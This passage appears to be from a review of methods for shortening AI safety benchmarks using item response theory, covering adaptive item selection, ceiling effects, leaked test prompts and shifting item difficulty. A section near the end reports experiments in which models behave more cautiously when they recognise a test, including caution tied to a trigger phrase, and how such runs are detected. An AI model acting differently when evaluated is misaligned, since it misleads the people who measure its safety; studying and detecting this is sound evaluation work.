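An evaluator learns most from an answer that could have gone either way. Fisher information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures this. Take an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. For a model at ability 0, *P* is 0.5, so the information is 4 × 0.25 = 1. A model at ability 3 responds safely 99.8% of the time, and the information is only about 0.01, because the evaluator could have predicted the answer. Here is the same item with two others:

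| Item | Safe responses at ability 0 | Information at ability 0 | Safe responses at ability 3 | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 95.3% | 0.05 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 3 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 50% | 1.00 |

The second item has lower discrimination than the first but is more than four times as informative about the stronger model, because high discrimination helps only when a model's ability is close to the item's difficulty.

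Information adds up across items. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items like the first one would give a standard error of 0.2 for a model at ability 0, but about 2 for a model at ability 3.

The two-parameter version of IRT also weights each item by its discrimination. A safe response to an item with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much towards a model's estimated ability as a safe response to one with a discrimination of 0.5. Two models with the same raw score can therefore get different ability estimates. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, warns that this can easily mislead readers.

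These weights, which come from the answers, can make an imbalance worse. In the earlier example of eight fraud prompts and two privacy prompts, suppose models that are safe on fraud are no safer than others on privacy. The fitted ability will then mostly track fraud, because eight of the ten items measure it, and the privacy prompts will get low discrimination. A short test of the most informative items might contain only fraud prompts. IRT also assumes that a model's answers to different items are independent once its ability is taken into account. Near-copies break this assumption, so IRT counts eight versions of one question as more evidence than they provide.

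### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same items. To build one, researchers run calibration models on the whole suite, fit the IRT formula, and calculate how informative each item is about each of those models. The simplest rule is to add up each item's information across the models and take the items with the highest totals, but this can pick many items that are informative about the same few models.

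A better rule adds one item at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the models' combined standard errors. Suppose the items chosen so far provide a total information of 4 for one model and 1 for another. An item that adds 1 to the first total lowers that model's standard error from 0.50 to 0.45, while an item that adds 1 to the second lowers the other model's from 1.00 to 0.71, more than five times the reduction. The rule therefore favours items that improve the estimates for the models the test measures least precisely.

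An adaptive test chooses different items for each model:

1. Set the model's estimated ability to 0.
2. Give it the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate from all its answers so far.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

For example, suppose the first item has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and the model responds safely. If the evaluator starts by assuming, as is usual, that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the ability estimate rises from 0 to 0.52. The next item should be slightly harder, say with *b* = 0.5 and the same discrimination. Another safe response would raise the estimate to 0.90, and an unsafe one would lower it to 0.16.

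Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted an IRT model to the results of 102 models on six capability suites, then tested six other models at many points during their training. They also used the rankings from one suite to predict rankings on another suite that tests a similar ability. With ten items, the predictions were off by an average of 20.0 places for random items, 14.1 for random items scored with IRT, and 10.1 for adaptively chosen items. With 500 items, all three were off by about 8 to 9 places. This is evidence that rankings agree across suites, but only for capability tests.

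Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. On the knowledge test MMLU, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. A question with the wrong answer key doesn't separate strong models from weak ones, so its discrimination is low. Coverage-based selection has no such protection, and might even favour a garbled prompt because it is unlike the others. But a prompt about a rare harm can also have low discrimination, if safety on that harm is unrelated to safety on the rest of the suite. An evaluator can't tell from discrimination alone whether an item is broken or measures something different.

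Adaptive tests repeatedly use the most informative items and always start with the same one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that an item no longer measures what it used to once it circulates among candidates. Makers of tests for people therefore sometimes withhold the item the procedure selected. The problem is at least as serious for safety tests, because AI developers could train models on a leaked item.

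### Six safety suites

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety suites. They took results for four suites from HELM Safety and spent about $100 running 29 models on the other two. The suites include open-ended harmful requests and multiple-choice questions. One suite, WMDP, tests biology knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon, so a model counts as safe on an item if it gets the answer wrong.

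They repeatedly held out ten models at random, fitted IRT to the rest, and checked how well a short test reproduced the full suite's ranking of those ten. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 such splits. The table shows Spearman's rho at the smallest test size they tried at which the adaptive method reached about 0.90. It never did on SafetyBench, so that row shows the largest size they tried:

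| Suite | Models | Items in suite | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed test | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
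| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

(The fixed test here is the one that adds items to reduce the standard errors.)

On AIR-Bench, six selected items, about 0.1% of the suite, ranked ten unseen models nearly as the whole suite did. Random selection did worse, mainly because of which items it picked. It was also at a disadvantage because six pass-or-fail answers allow only seven possible scores, so some of the ten models must tie, but scoring the random items with IRT, which can separate tied models, raised rho only to 0.74.

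The advantage over random selection shrank quickly as items were added. With 38 items the adaptive method scored 0.94 and random selection 0.93, and by about 50 items all the methods performed similarly. Spagliardi and colleagues think this is because AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items. The selection methods use them up quickly, and a larger random sample picks up some of them by chance.

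An average rho of 0.91 also means that, in a ranking of ten models, a model typically shifts by 1.2 places, compared with 2.1 places at 0.73. That is slightly worse than swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, which gives a rho of 0.94. A ranking this accurate may be enough to tell an unsafe model from a safe one, but an evaluator shouldn't use it to name the safest. Six prompts can also cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing from the result about which harms a model would assist with.

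On HarmBench, random selection did as well as the adaptive method. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method was ahead with only 19 items, at about 0.71 against about 0.46 for random selection, but it hardly improved as more items were added. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 with more than 3,000.

One possible reason is that SafetyBench has many items and few models. With ten of its 29 models held out, only 19 were left to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 items. Some items will separate 19 models neatly by luck, and a method that selects for high discrimination will pick those items. However, WMDP had equally few models, and the adaptive method did slightly better than random selection there.

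*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) supports the general worry with simulations. It compares four tools for fitting IRT, using artificial results generated under 18,000 conditions and based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Spagliardi and colleagues used a fast method, variational inference, and on some of their suites most models cluster near the top.

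They also proposed predicting where adaptive selection will help by checking how much discrimination varies between items. The idea is that selection matters more when a few items are very informative and many are poor. This worked only partly. SimpleSafetyTests has the least variation of the six suites but showed a large gain, and HarmBench has more variation but showed none.

Scoring may account for some of the lost information. Several of these suites have judges that grade responses on a scale, but Spagliardi and colleagues counted only the safest grade as safe. A slightly too helpful response therefore scored the same as full instructions for an attack. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapted the method to continuous scores, including those from language model judges. Their procedure also estimates the uncertainty of each comparison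 between models. On five benchmarks, it used 2% of the items and was right in 99% of the comparisons it marked as confident. A safety ranking that leaves close calls open may be more useful than a complete order.

### Models near the ceiling

Many safety suites are now too easy for raw scores to separate the best models. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT still distinguishes these models, because their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with raw scores of 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units in estimated ability.

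But the raw scores already separate those two models. On 1,000 items, one failed 43 times and the other once. What IRT mostly does here is stretch the top of the scale. To see this, imagine a suite of 1,000 identical items with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and estimate ability from the answers alone:

| Unsafe responses | Raw score | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 95.7% | 3.10 | 0.16 |
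| 3 | 99.7% | 5.81 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

Identical items provide no information beyond the raw score, yet the first and last models are still 3.8 units apart. The last two models are 1.1 units apart because of only two responses out of 1,000. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 units, so it could easily be chance.

If a model has no failures, its answers alone would put its ability at infinity. Its estimate is finite only because the software starts by assuming that very high abilities are unlikely, so the number depends heavily on that assumption. Spagliardi and colleagues give the formula for the standard error but don't report standard errors for the models near the ceiling.

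The same imprecision occurs at the bottom of the scale. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to 29 models' answers on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. One version of GPT-4o had an unusually low estimated ability of about −1.8, with a wide confidence interval.

Near the ceiling, IRT can add information by ranking two models that each fail five items according to which five they failed. This only helps if the discriminations are accurate, and they are hard to estimate for items that almost every model passes. IRT hardly changed the overall order, with a rho of at least 0.97 between estimated ability and raw score on all six suites. An evaluator who needs to separate the safest models would probably do better to write harder items.

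### Eight suites and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated with many more models. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight suites, including four also used in other rankings in this field: AdvBench, HarmBench, TruthfulQA and the hard version of OR-Bench. They removed items that had no usable answers or that every model answered the same way, which reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067.

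They first checked whether discrimination estimates stay consistent across different sets of models. They split the models into two halves at random, fitted IRT to each half, took the 25 most discriminating items from the first fit, and checked the discrimination of those items in the second. With an ordinary fit, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so most of their apparent discrimination was luck. When the researchers added an assumption to the fit that extreme values are unlikely, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

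For the compression tests, the researchers made 20 random splits of the models, each time calibrating on 75% and testing on the remaining 25%. This left more than 40 held-out models per split, compared with ten in the other study. For each test size, they drew 100 random sets of items with the same number from each suite as the selected set. They used the same statistical adjustment to estimate the full score from both kinds of set, so any difference between the estimates should come from the choice of items.

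They built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of three broad abilities they had found in the data:

| Test | Error, selected | Error, random | Rho, selected | Rho, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

These errors are probably on a score from 0 to 1, which makes them roughly four to seven percentage points. The researchers' blog post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describes them as about 5% of a standard deviation, but that can't be right, because errors that small would give a rho of nearly 1. Selection clearly helped for truthfulness, where a random test ranked the models poorly, but it made almost no difference for contextual harm.

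Adaptive tests had the largest advantage over random items when they were very short. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated full scores on the HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench suites with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and reproduced the rankings with a rho of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the error was 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random items estimated the scores at least as well as adaptive ones on five of the eight suites.

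The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, since random selection did just as well on it in the earlier study. They used different sets of models, and HarmBench had 400 items in one study and 296 in the other. Spagliardi and colleagues also measured only the ranking of ten models, whereas the 18% to 34% refers to errors in scores. A method can estimate scores more accurately without changing the ranking much.

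An evaluator can usually run 50 prompts without difficulty, so adaptive selection matters most when each item takes a lot of time or money, for example when a person has to judge the response or when a developer wants to test hundreds of versions of a model during training. Setting it up also takes a lot of data. The AIR-Bench calibration used about 467,000 responses, and the savings come only when people reuse the item estimates for new models.

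### What the short test is a copy of

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried to reproduce the average of all eight suites. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests, while several of the other suites give credit for refusing harmful ones, so a strict model's good and bad scores partly cancel out in the average. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing a harmless request raised the average, the ranking became much easier to reproduce from 25 items:

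| Target | Rho, random items | Rho, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of eight suites | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Reversing one score helped random selection more than switching to adaptive items did. The researchers conclude that evaluators should decide whether a combined score makes sense before looking for an efficient way to estimate it.

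That is good advice, but few people would want to rank models by the reversed average, since it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests. It is easier to copy because it comes closer to measuring only how readily a model refuses. The plain average is harder to copy partly because it includes a trade-off that evaluators care about. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that the target ranking was a good one.

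### Random samples and samples of the hardest prompts

Some benchmark designers shorten their suites without IRT. SoSBench has 3,000 requests for dangerous scientific help, 500 in each of six subjects, including chemistry and pharmacology. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBENCH*, made the shorter SoSBench-Lite by drawing 50 prompts at random from each subject. SoSBench-Lite's ranking of models correlated with the full suite's at a rho of 0.990.

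The 26 models tested were unusually easy to rank. The share of responses that broke the safety policy ranged from 10.6% to 87.8%, while the standard error of a score based on 300 prompts is at most about three percentage points. But two versions of Claude had rates of 14.1% and 14.5%, which are too close to rank reliably even with the full 3,000 prompts.

The shorter suite also seems better for ranking models than for estimating their failure rates. In a later experiment on attacks that try to bypass safety training, the researchers first ran four models on SoSBench-Lite without any attack. The models' failure rates were 7 to 12 percentage points lower than on the full suite. For example, o4-mini's rate was 23% instead of 31%. Sampling error alone would rarely produce gaps that large, so the runs or the judging probably differed in some other way too.

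The 300 prompts are a random sample from a pool that the researchers had already selected partly by how earlier models responded. While building the full suite, they tested candidate prompts on three small models and aimed to exclude those that never drew a harmful answer.

SafetyFlow, an automated system for building safety suites, relies on this kind of filter much more. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyFlow*, started with two million harmful texts. Software agents removed near-duplicates, using text embeddings, and discarded prompts that failed to draw an unsafe response from any of a set of models. This left 23,446 prompts. The researchers also built versions of the suite without each step:

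| Version | Prompts | Gap between safest and least safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Full process | 23,446 | 33.4 points |
| Near-duplicates left in | 46,534 | 27.6 points |
| Easy prompts left in | 69,436 | 12.7 points |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two selection methods on safety prompts. Removing similar texts halved the suite and slightly widened the gap between models. Removing prompts that were easy for models cut the suite by two-thirds and widened the gap far more. A wider gap should make a ranking more repeatable, since chance is less likely to reverse it, but it doesn't make the ranking more valid. The choice of models used for filtering also affects which prompts remain.

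Zhu and colleagues then tested how stable the scores of four models were as the suite shrank. Smaller suites exaggerated the differences between models and gave unstable results, so they settled on about 22,500 prompts, a surprisingly large number next to the 300 in SoSBench-Lite. But they shrank the suite by keeping the prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from the most models, rather than a random sample, so each smaller version was also a harder test. Scores could have shifted because the prompts were harder, not because there were too few of them. With 2,500 random prompts, the score of a model that is safe 80% of the time would have a standard error of only 0.8 points.

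### Held-out models with close relatives

In both IRT studies, the short tests worked on models that had not been used to choose the items. This is a fair test of fidelity, but both teams split their models at random, so a held-out model will often have had a close relative among the calibration models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list includes 36 models from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral, and it has GPT-4o mini twice, once under its general name and once as a dated version.

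The researchers' results show how alike some of these models are. A 40-item test could not distinguish 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models on any suite, and 24 of those 41 pairs were versions or sizes of a model from the same company. Holding out every model from one developer, or every model released after a certain date, would be a harder test, but neither team did this. Zhang and colleagues found that some methods for shortening capability benchmarks became much less accurate on models stronger than those used for calibration.

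Hofmann and colleagues describe one way an adaptive test can fail on stronger models. Questions that no calibration model answered correctly all get about the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't distinguish between them. They recommend refitting regularly with new results, since an item's estimated difficulty depends on which models were tested.

If every calibration model refuses a request, their responses to that item do not vary, and both teams drop such items when they build fixed tests. Dropping them does not affect the ranking of those models. But a new model might comply with one of these requests, perhaps because its developer changed the safety training, and the short test would no longer contain the prompt that could reveal it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that although their short tests reproduce the full suites, this does not show that those suites predict safety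 in deployment or that the same items will stay informative for future models.

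## Whether safety items have a fixed difficulty

A short test built from earlier models' answers works only if each item stays about as hard as it was for those models. This is an objection to the comparison with optimisation, where the mathematical functions never change, so benchmark designers can learn which ones are hard and build a balanced suite from them. Nearly all models today may refuse a harmful request that half of all models complied with two years ago, and rewording it may make it hard again. If the difficulty of safety items keeps changing, a set that is balanced now won't stay balanced, and the ranking it produces may not last.

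### Hardness depends on the algorithm

Optimisation problems don't have a fixed difficulty either. For example, a function might have three possible inputs, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the task might be to find a 0. One algorithm tries the inputs from left to right and another from right to left. If the only 0 is on the left, the first algorithm needs one try and the second needs three, and the reverse is true if the only 0 is on the right. There are eight such functions, and the two algorithms perform equally well over all eight. Each finds a 0 on the first try for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and fails on the function that has no 0.

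The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. Sala and Müller (2020) explain in *Benchmarking for Metaheuristic Black-Box Optimization* that algorithms that never try the same input twice all perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Real problems are a more regular subset, and on many such subsets some algorithms do better overall than others. Even there, an algorithm does well because it suits the structure of the problems, so the same problem can be easy for one algorithm and hard for another.

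The function and its features stay fixed, apart from sampling error. A prompt's wording is also fixed, and so is its embedding if everyone uses the same embedding model. Coverage-based selection uses only these features, so the objection applies mainly to response-based selection, which depends on estimates of difficulty.

Coverage-based selection still needs models to treat similar items similarly. Sala and Müller cite a review that sets the same condition for optimisation benchmarks, where an algorithm that is good at one problem should probably be good at similar ones. They add that for many real problems it isn't yet clear what "similar" means. With safety prompts, the link between wording and behaviour can also change over time, for instance when a developer trains a model on one of two similar prompts. People can also change their minds about what counts as a safe response, whereas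 a lower value is always better when minimising a function.

### Shared shifts and model-specific shifts

A change in difficulty matters most for a ranking if it affects some models more than others. Suppose Model G has an ability of 1 and Model H has an ability of 0.5, and a suite consists of items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Here are their expected scores before and after a change in difficulty:

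| Change in difficulty | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 62% |
| One unit harder for both models | 50% | 38% |
| One unit harder for G only | 50% | 62% |

The shared shift lowers both scores but keeps G ahead, while the shift that affects only G reverses the order. If all the answers depend on a single ability, no shared shift can reverse the expected order, even if some items shift more than others. A shared shift can still make the order harder to detect, because scores bunch together when items become very easy or very hard.

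That guarantee does not hold when models have different strengths. In the earlier example, Model A was better on fraud prompts and Model B on privacy prompts. If fraud prompts became so easy that every model passed them, A would stay at 80% and B would rise to 100%. The ranking would reverse because only the privacy prompts would still separate the two models.

Coding tests offer a way to measure the two kinds of shift. A coding agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. A scaffold that helps every model equally produces a shared shift. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 35 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 software tasks, using ten models and ten scaffolds in various combinations. Differences between models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 14%, and particular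 combinations of model and scaffold for 5%. Only this last share can reorder models tested in the same scaffold. When two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, their order changed in two of 15 comparisons, and the gaps were small in both.

### The models behind the estimate

IRT software usually sets the average ability of the calibration models to 0. If an evaluator replaces them with a stronger group, the same items get lower difficulties. This shift only moves the scale's zero point. The difficulty estimates can also be wrong, which is a more serious problem.

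Bulut reports a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 models are too few to recover item properties well. Spagliardi and colleagues had fewer than 30 models on two of their six safety suites. Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to simulate answers from their fitted formula, refit the formula to those answers, and check whether they recover the item properties they started with.

Bulut followed this advice on simulated leaderboards with as few as 27 runs, using a simpler formula that gives all items the same discrimination. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. A small number of models may therefore be enough to estimate difficulty, even when it is too small to estimate discrimination. But the test was favourable, because the simulated answers came from the same kind of formula that Bulut fitted to them.

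Difficulty estimates can be very stable when they are based on many models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions separately from two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. Both groups came from one leaderboard, however, whose models fall into only 50 combinations of base family and size. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics problems from 35 models, and adding two weaker models hardly changed the order of difficulty. But the second estimate still included the original 35 models, so a large change was unlikely. These results show that difficulty is stable within a population of models, but not that it would be the same for a new kind of model.

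An item can also be harder for one family of models than for another of equal ability. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such items in five capability suites, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They split the models into two halves, keeping each owner's models together. They used one half to find items on which some families did better than their general performance predicted. They then kept the 50% of items with the smallest family differences, while preserving the suite's mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the other half of the models on those items. Finally, they swapped the two halves of the models and repeated the process.

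The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switching places. But pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other switched much more often. The table compares this with random sets that had the same number of items and the same mix:

| Suite | Close pairs reversed, items with small family differences | Close pairs reversed, typical random set |
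|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five suites, the ranking of two closely matched models depended heavily on whether the suite included items that suited particular model families. No family benefited consistently across suites. Close pairs within a family also switched order more often than on random sets, but the effect was smaller, so family differences explain only part of the result.

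Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using results from 81 models. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models after matching them on estimated refusal ability. On a handful of the 398 items, one company's models were still more likely to pass. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The companies' models may have different strengths on these three types of request, though real differences on particular items remain possible.

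Other results in the same study suggest that HarmBench measures more than one ability. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and used the rest to predict them. With a single ability per model, the standard formula gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 63%, and adding an allowance for lucky passes raised this to 72%. Giving each model a separate ability for each type of request raised it to 77%. The ranking could therefore change, as it did in the example with Models A and B, even if HarmBench items became easier for all models.

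### Training on published prompts

Developers can make a test item easier by training on it, whether or not they mean to. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a safety-training corpus with the prompts in three test suites. The corpus contained 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts, 185 of them word for word, but only two of AdvBench's 520 prompts and three of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. The paper's reported results exclude the overlapping prompts. A developer who didn't check for overlap could gain an advantage on BeaverTails but almost none on AdvBench.

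This kind of shift differs by model because developers train on different data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which are trained only to predict text, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

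Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that decide whether a request is harmful, on prompts from published collections and on 145 newly written ones. Some models lost far more accuracy on the new prompts than others did. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while one of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guardrails' training data may have included the published prompts. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research work, which may also have made them harder. Guardrails only classify text, so chat models might respond differently.

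Training also changes models between versions, even if nobody trains on the test. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on the same 200 items from each of five suites. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance. Of these changes, 47.5% were for the worse.

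On the XSTest items, the first-generation order was Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Yi, and the third-generation order was Gemma, Yi, Mistral and Qwen. The two orders have a rho of −0.8, but with only four models, a reversal that strong could easily be chance. Across all five suites, 55% of model pairs changed order between generations, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers used non-standard versions of four suites, including XSTest, and some of the newer models were larger. Still, an old ranking of these four model lines would have been of little use for choosing between the new versions. The models changed while the items stayed the same, so new item estimates alone would not have updated the ranking.

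### The same request in different words

Changing how a prompt expresses a request can also change its difficulty, even when the change is as relatively mild as translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared items in English with the same items in other languages, after putting the difficulties on a comparable scale. On MGSM, a mathematics suite, an average of 48.3% of items differed significantly in difficulty between the two languages, and the average shift was 1.14 units. On MMLU, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 units. Across both suites, the average shift corresponded to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

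Translation changed which questions were harder than others. If it had made every question harder by the same amount, the adjustment would have removed the effect. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU items had shifted. An evaluator who calibrates a short test in English therefore can't assume that a translation will contain the same mix of easy and hard items.

These are capability questions, and safety training may transfer between languages differently from mathematical skill. Gaikwad's translations of HarmBench requests drew more unsafe responses than the English originals, but a test of one model can't show whether translation would change how models rank. It probably would if some developers had done much more safety training than others in those languages.

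Adversarial rewording is a harder case because the rewriter is looking for wording that makes a model comply. If the rewriter tests versions on one model and keeps those that work, the final prompts will tend to be especially hard for that model, and using them to compare it with other models would bias the comparison against it. Making the same number of rewording attempts on each model would be fairer, but the models would then no longer answer identical items.

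### Standards that depend on the user

The correct response to the same request can depend on who is asking. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a suite built around such cases. For example, most people who ask how to start a fire quickly may be planning a camping trip, but a model might need to refuse someone with a conviction for arson. The suite has 157 user profiles, which describe medical conditions or criminal records, and 1,507 instructions that are harmful only for users with particular profiles. Another 429 instructions come from healthy users with no criminal record, and a model should carry these out.

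The researchers collected the harmful instructions in several ways. People assigned profiles to prompts from an older collection, and the researchers kept the pairs on which GPT-4o agreed. GPT-4o also wrote new instructions for each profile, which people then checked. Other instructions came from templates in which a user asks to buy a product that is dangerous for someone with their medical condition. A small Llama model judged whether each response was a refusal, and its judgments matched people's on 92 of 100 sampled responses.

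The 18 models refused an average of only 18.6% of the harmful instructions, even though they had the user's profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, 63.8%, but carried out only 69.5% of the harmless instructions. Llama 3.1 70B carried out 94.9% of the harmless ones but refused only 18.4% of the harmful ones. Among the 15 general-purpose models, those that did better when the user was at risk tended to do worse when the user was not (rank correlation rho of about −0.55), even though the researchers had made the harmless instructions by changing the profiles attached to harmful ones.

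Difficulty is probably the wrong word for this kind of change, because the scoring rule has changed. A company can also change the rule by revising its policy, as OpenAI did when it dropped its ban on military uses. Replacing the judge can have a similar effect. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about how further training affects a model's safety can depend on which judge evaluates the responses.

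An evaluator can make the standard part of the item by specifying the user and the policy along with the request. The same request from a user with a given condition and from a healthy user would then be two items, each with a fixed scoring rule, as in optimisation. But the number of items grows quickly, and someone still has to decide which users and policies to include. Text embeddings might also place the two items close together, because they differ only in the description of the user.

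### Models that behave differently in a test

A model that recognises a safety test may be more careful than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much extra caution could change a model's results on 196 direct requests from HarmBench. They told each model that it was being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every request, the median increase in estimated ability was 1.69 units, and the largest was 3.94. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the median increase would raise a model's chance of a safe response from 50% to 84%. If one model recognised the test and a slightly safer model did not, a shift that large could easily reverse their order.

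The researchers also restricted the extra caution to each model's weakest category of harm, or to prompts containing a trigger phrase. These changes raised estimated ability by only 0.24 to 0.35 units, but they produced unusual patterns of answers. A model might refuse difficult requests in one category while complying with requests elsewhere that most models of its ability refuse. A statistic called person-fit measures how unlikely a set of answers is for a model of a given ability. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase.

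Person-fit detected only 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks much like one that really is safer. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks detected at least 94% of each type of run. The comparison can't be used for a new model, which has no earlier estimate. It would also show no change if a model recognised the test both times, because both estimates would be too high.

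The researchers told the models to be cautious, so the results show how much caution can change a score, but not how often models recognise tests on their own or how they would then behave. They also note that models trained to behave differently in tests might be harder to catch than models only told to do so.

Optimisation has no close equivalent. The algorithms in the SELECTOR experiment could not distinguish a benchmark function from an engineer's simulation, so they could not search less thoroughly on one of them. An algorithm's designer may still tune it to a well-known suite, much as a developer may train a model on published prompts.

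### What re-estimation can repair

Refitting IRT with results from new models corrects some of these problems. It shows which items have become too easy to be worth running, and it can distinguish the difficulty of very hard items that no earlier model passed, which is one reason Hofmann and colleagues recommend it. To compare old and new results on one scale, an evaluator also needs a fixed reference, such as old models with public weights. Anyone can rerun the same version of these models, just as organisers of solver competitions rerun old solvers.

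Refitting can't correct a shift that affects only some models, because the standard formula gives each item a single difficulty. Suppose half the calibration models have trained on a leaked prompt. The prompt has a difficulty of −2 for those models and 1 for the others, with a discrimination of 1 for both groups. A model with an ability of 0 would pass 88% of the time if it had seen the prompt and 27% of the time if it had not. A single difficulty estimate would put both chances at about 58%, which is wrong for every model in the calibration set. Adding more models of both kinds would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

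An evaluator could fit a separate difficulty for each group of models, but this requires knowing which models belong together and having enough in each group. Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, which left two companies. They doubted that 21 models from one company and 11 from the other were enough for reliable separate estimates, so they used simpler comparisons.

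Refitting also can't detect a change in the standard of safe conduct, because it uses the labels the judge supplies. Someone has to review the items and score the responses again. Refitting also can't correct for models that act more cautiously when they recognise a test, because their extra caution would count as real safety.

Evaluators need to replace leaked prompts. Sala and Müller describe a similar proposal for optimisation, in which designers improve their algorithms on a small random set of problems and then compare them only on new problems of the same type. They say researchers in black-box optimisation have paid remarkably little attention to it. New optimisation problems are often easy to make, but a person has to check each new safety prompt and decide on its correct response.

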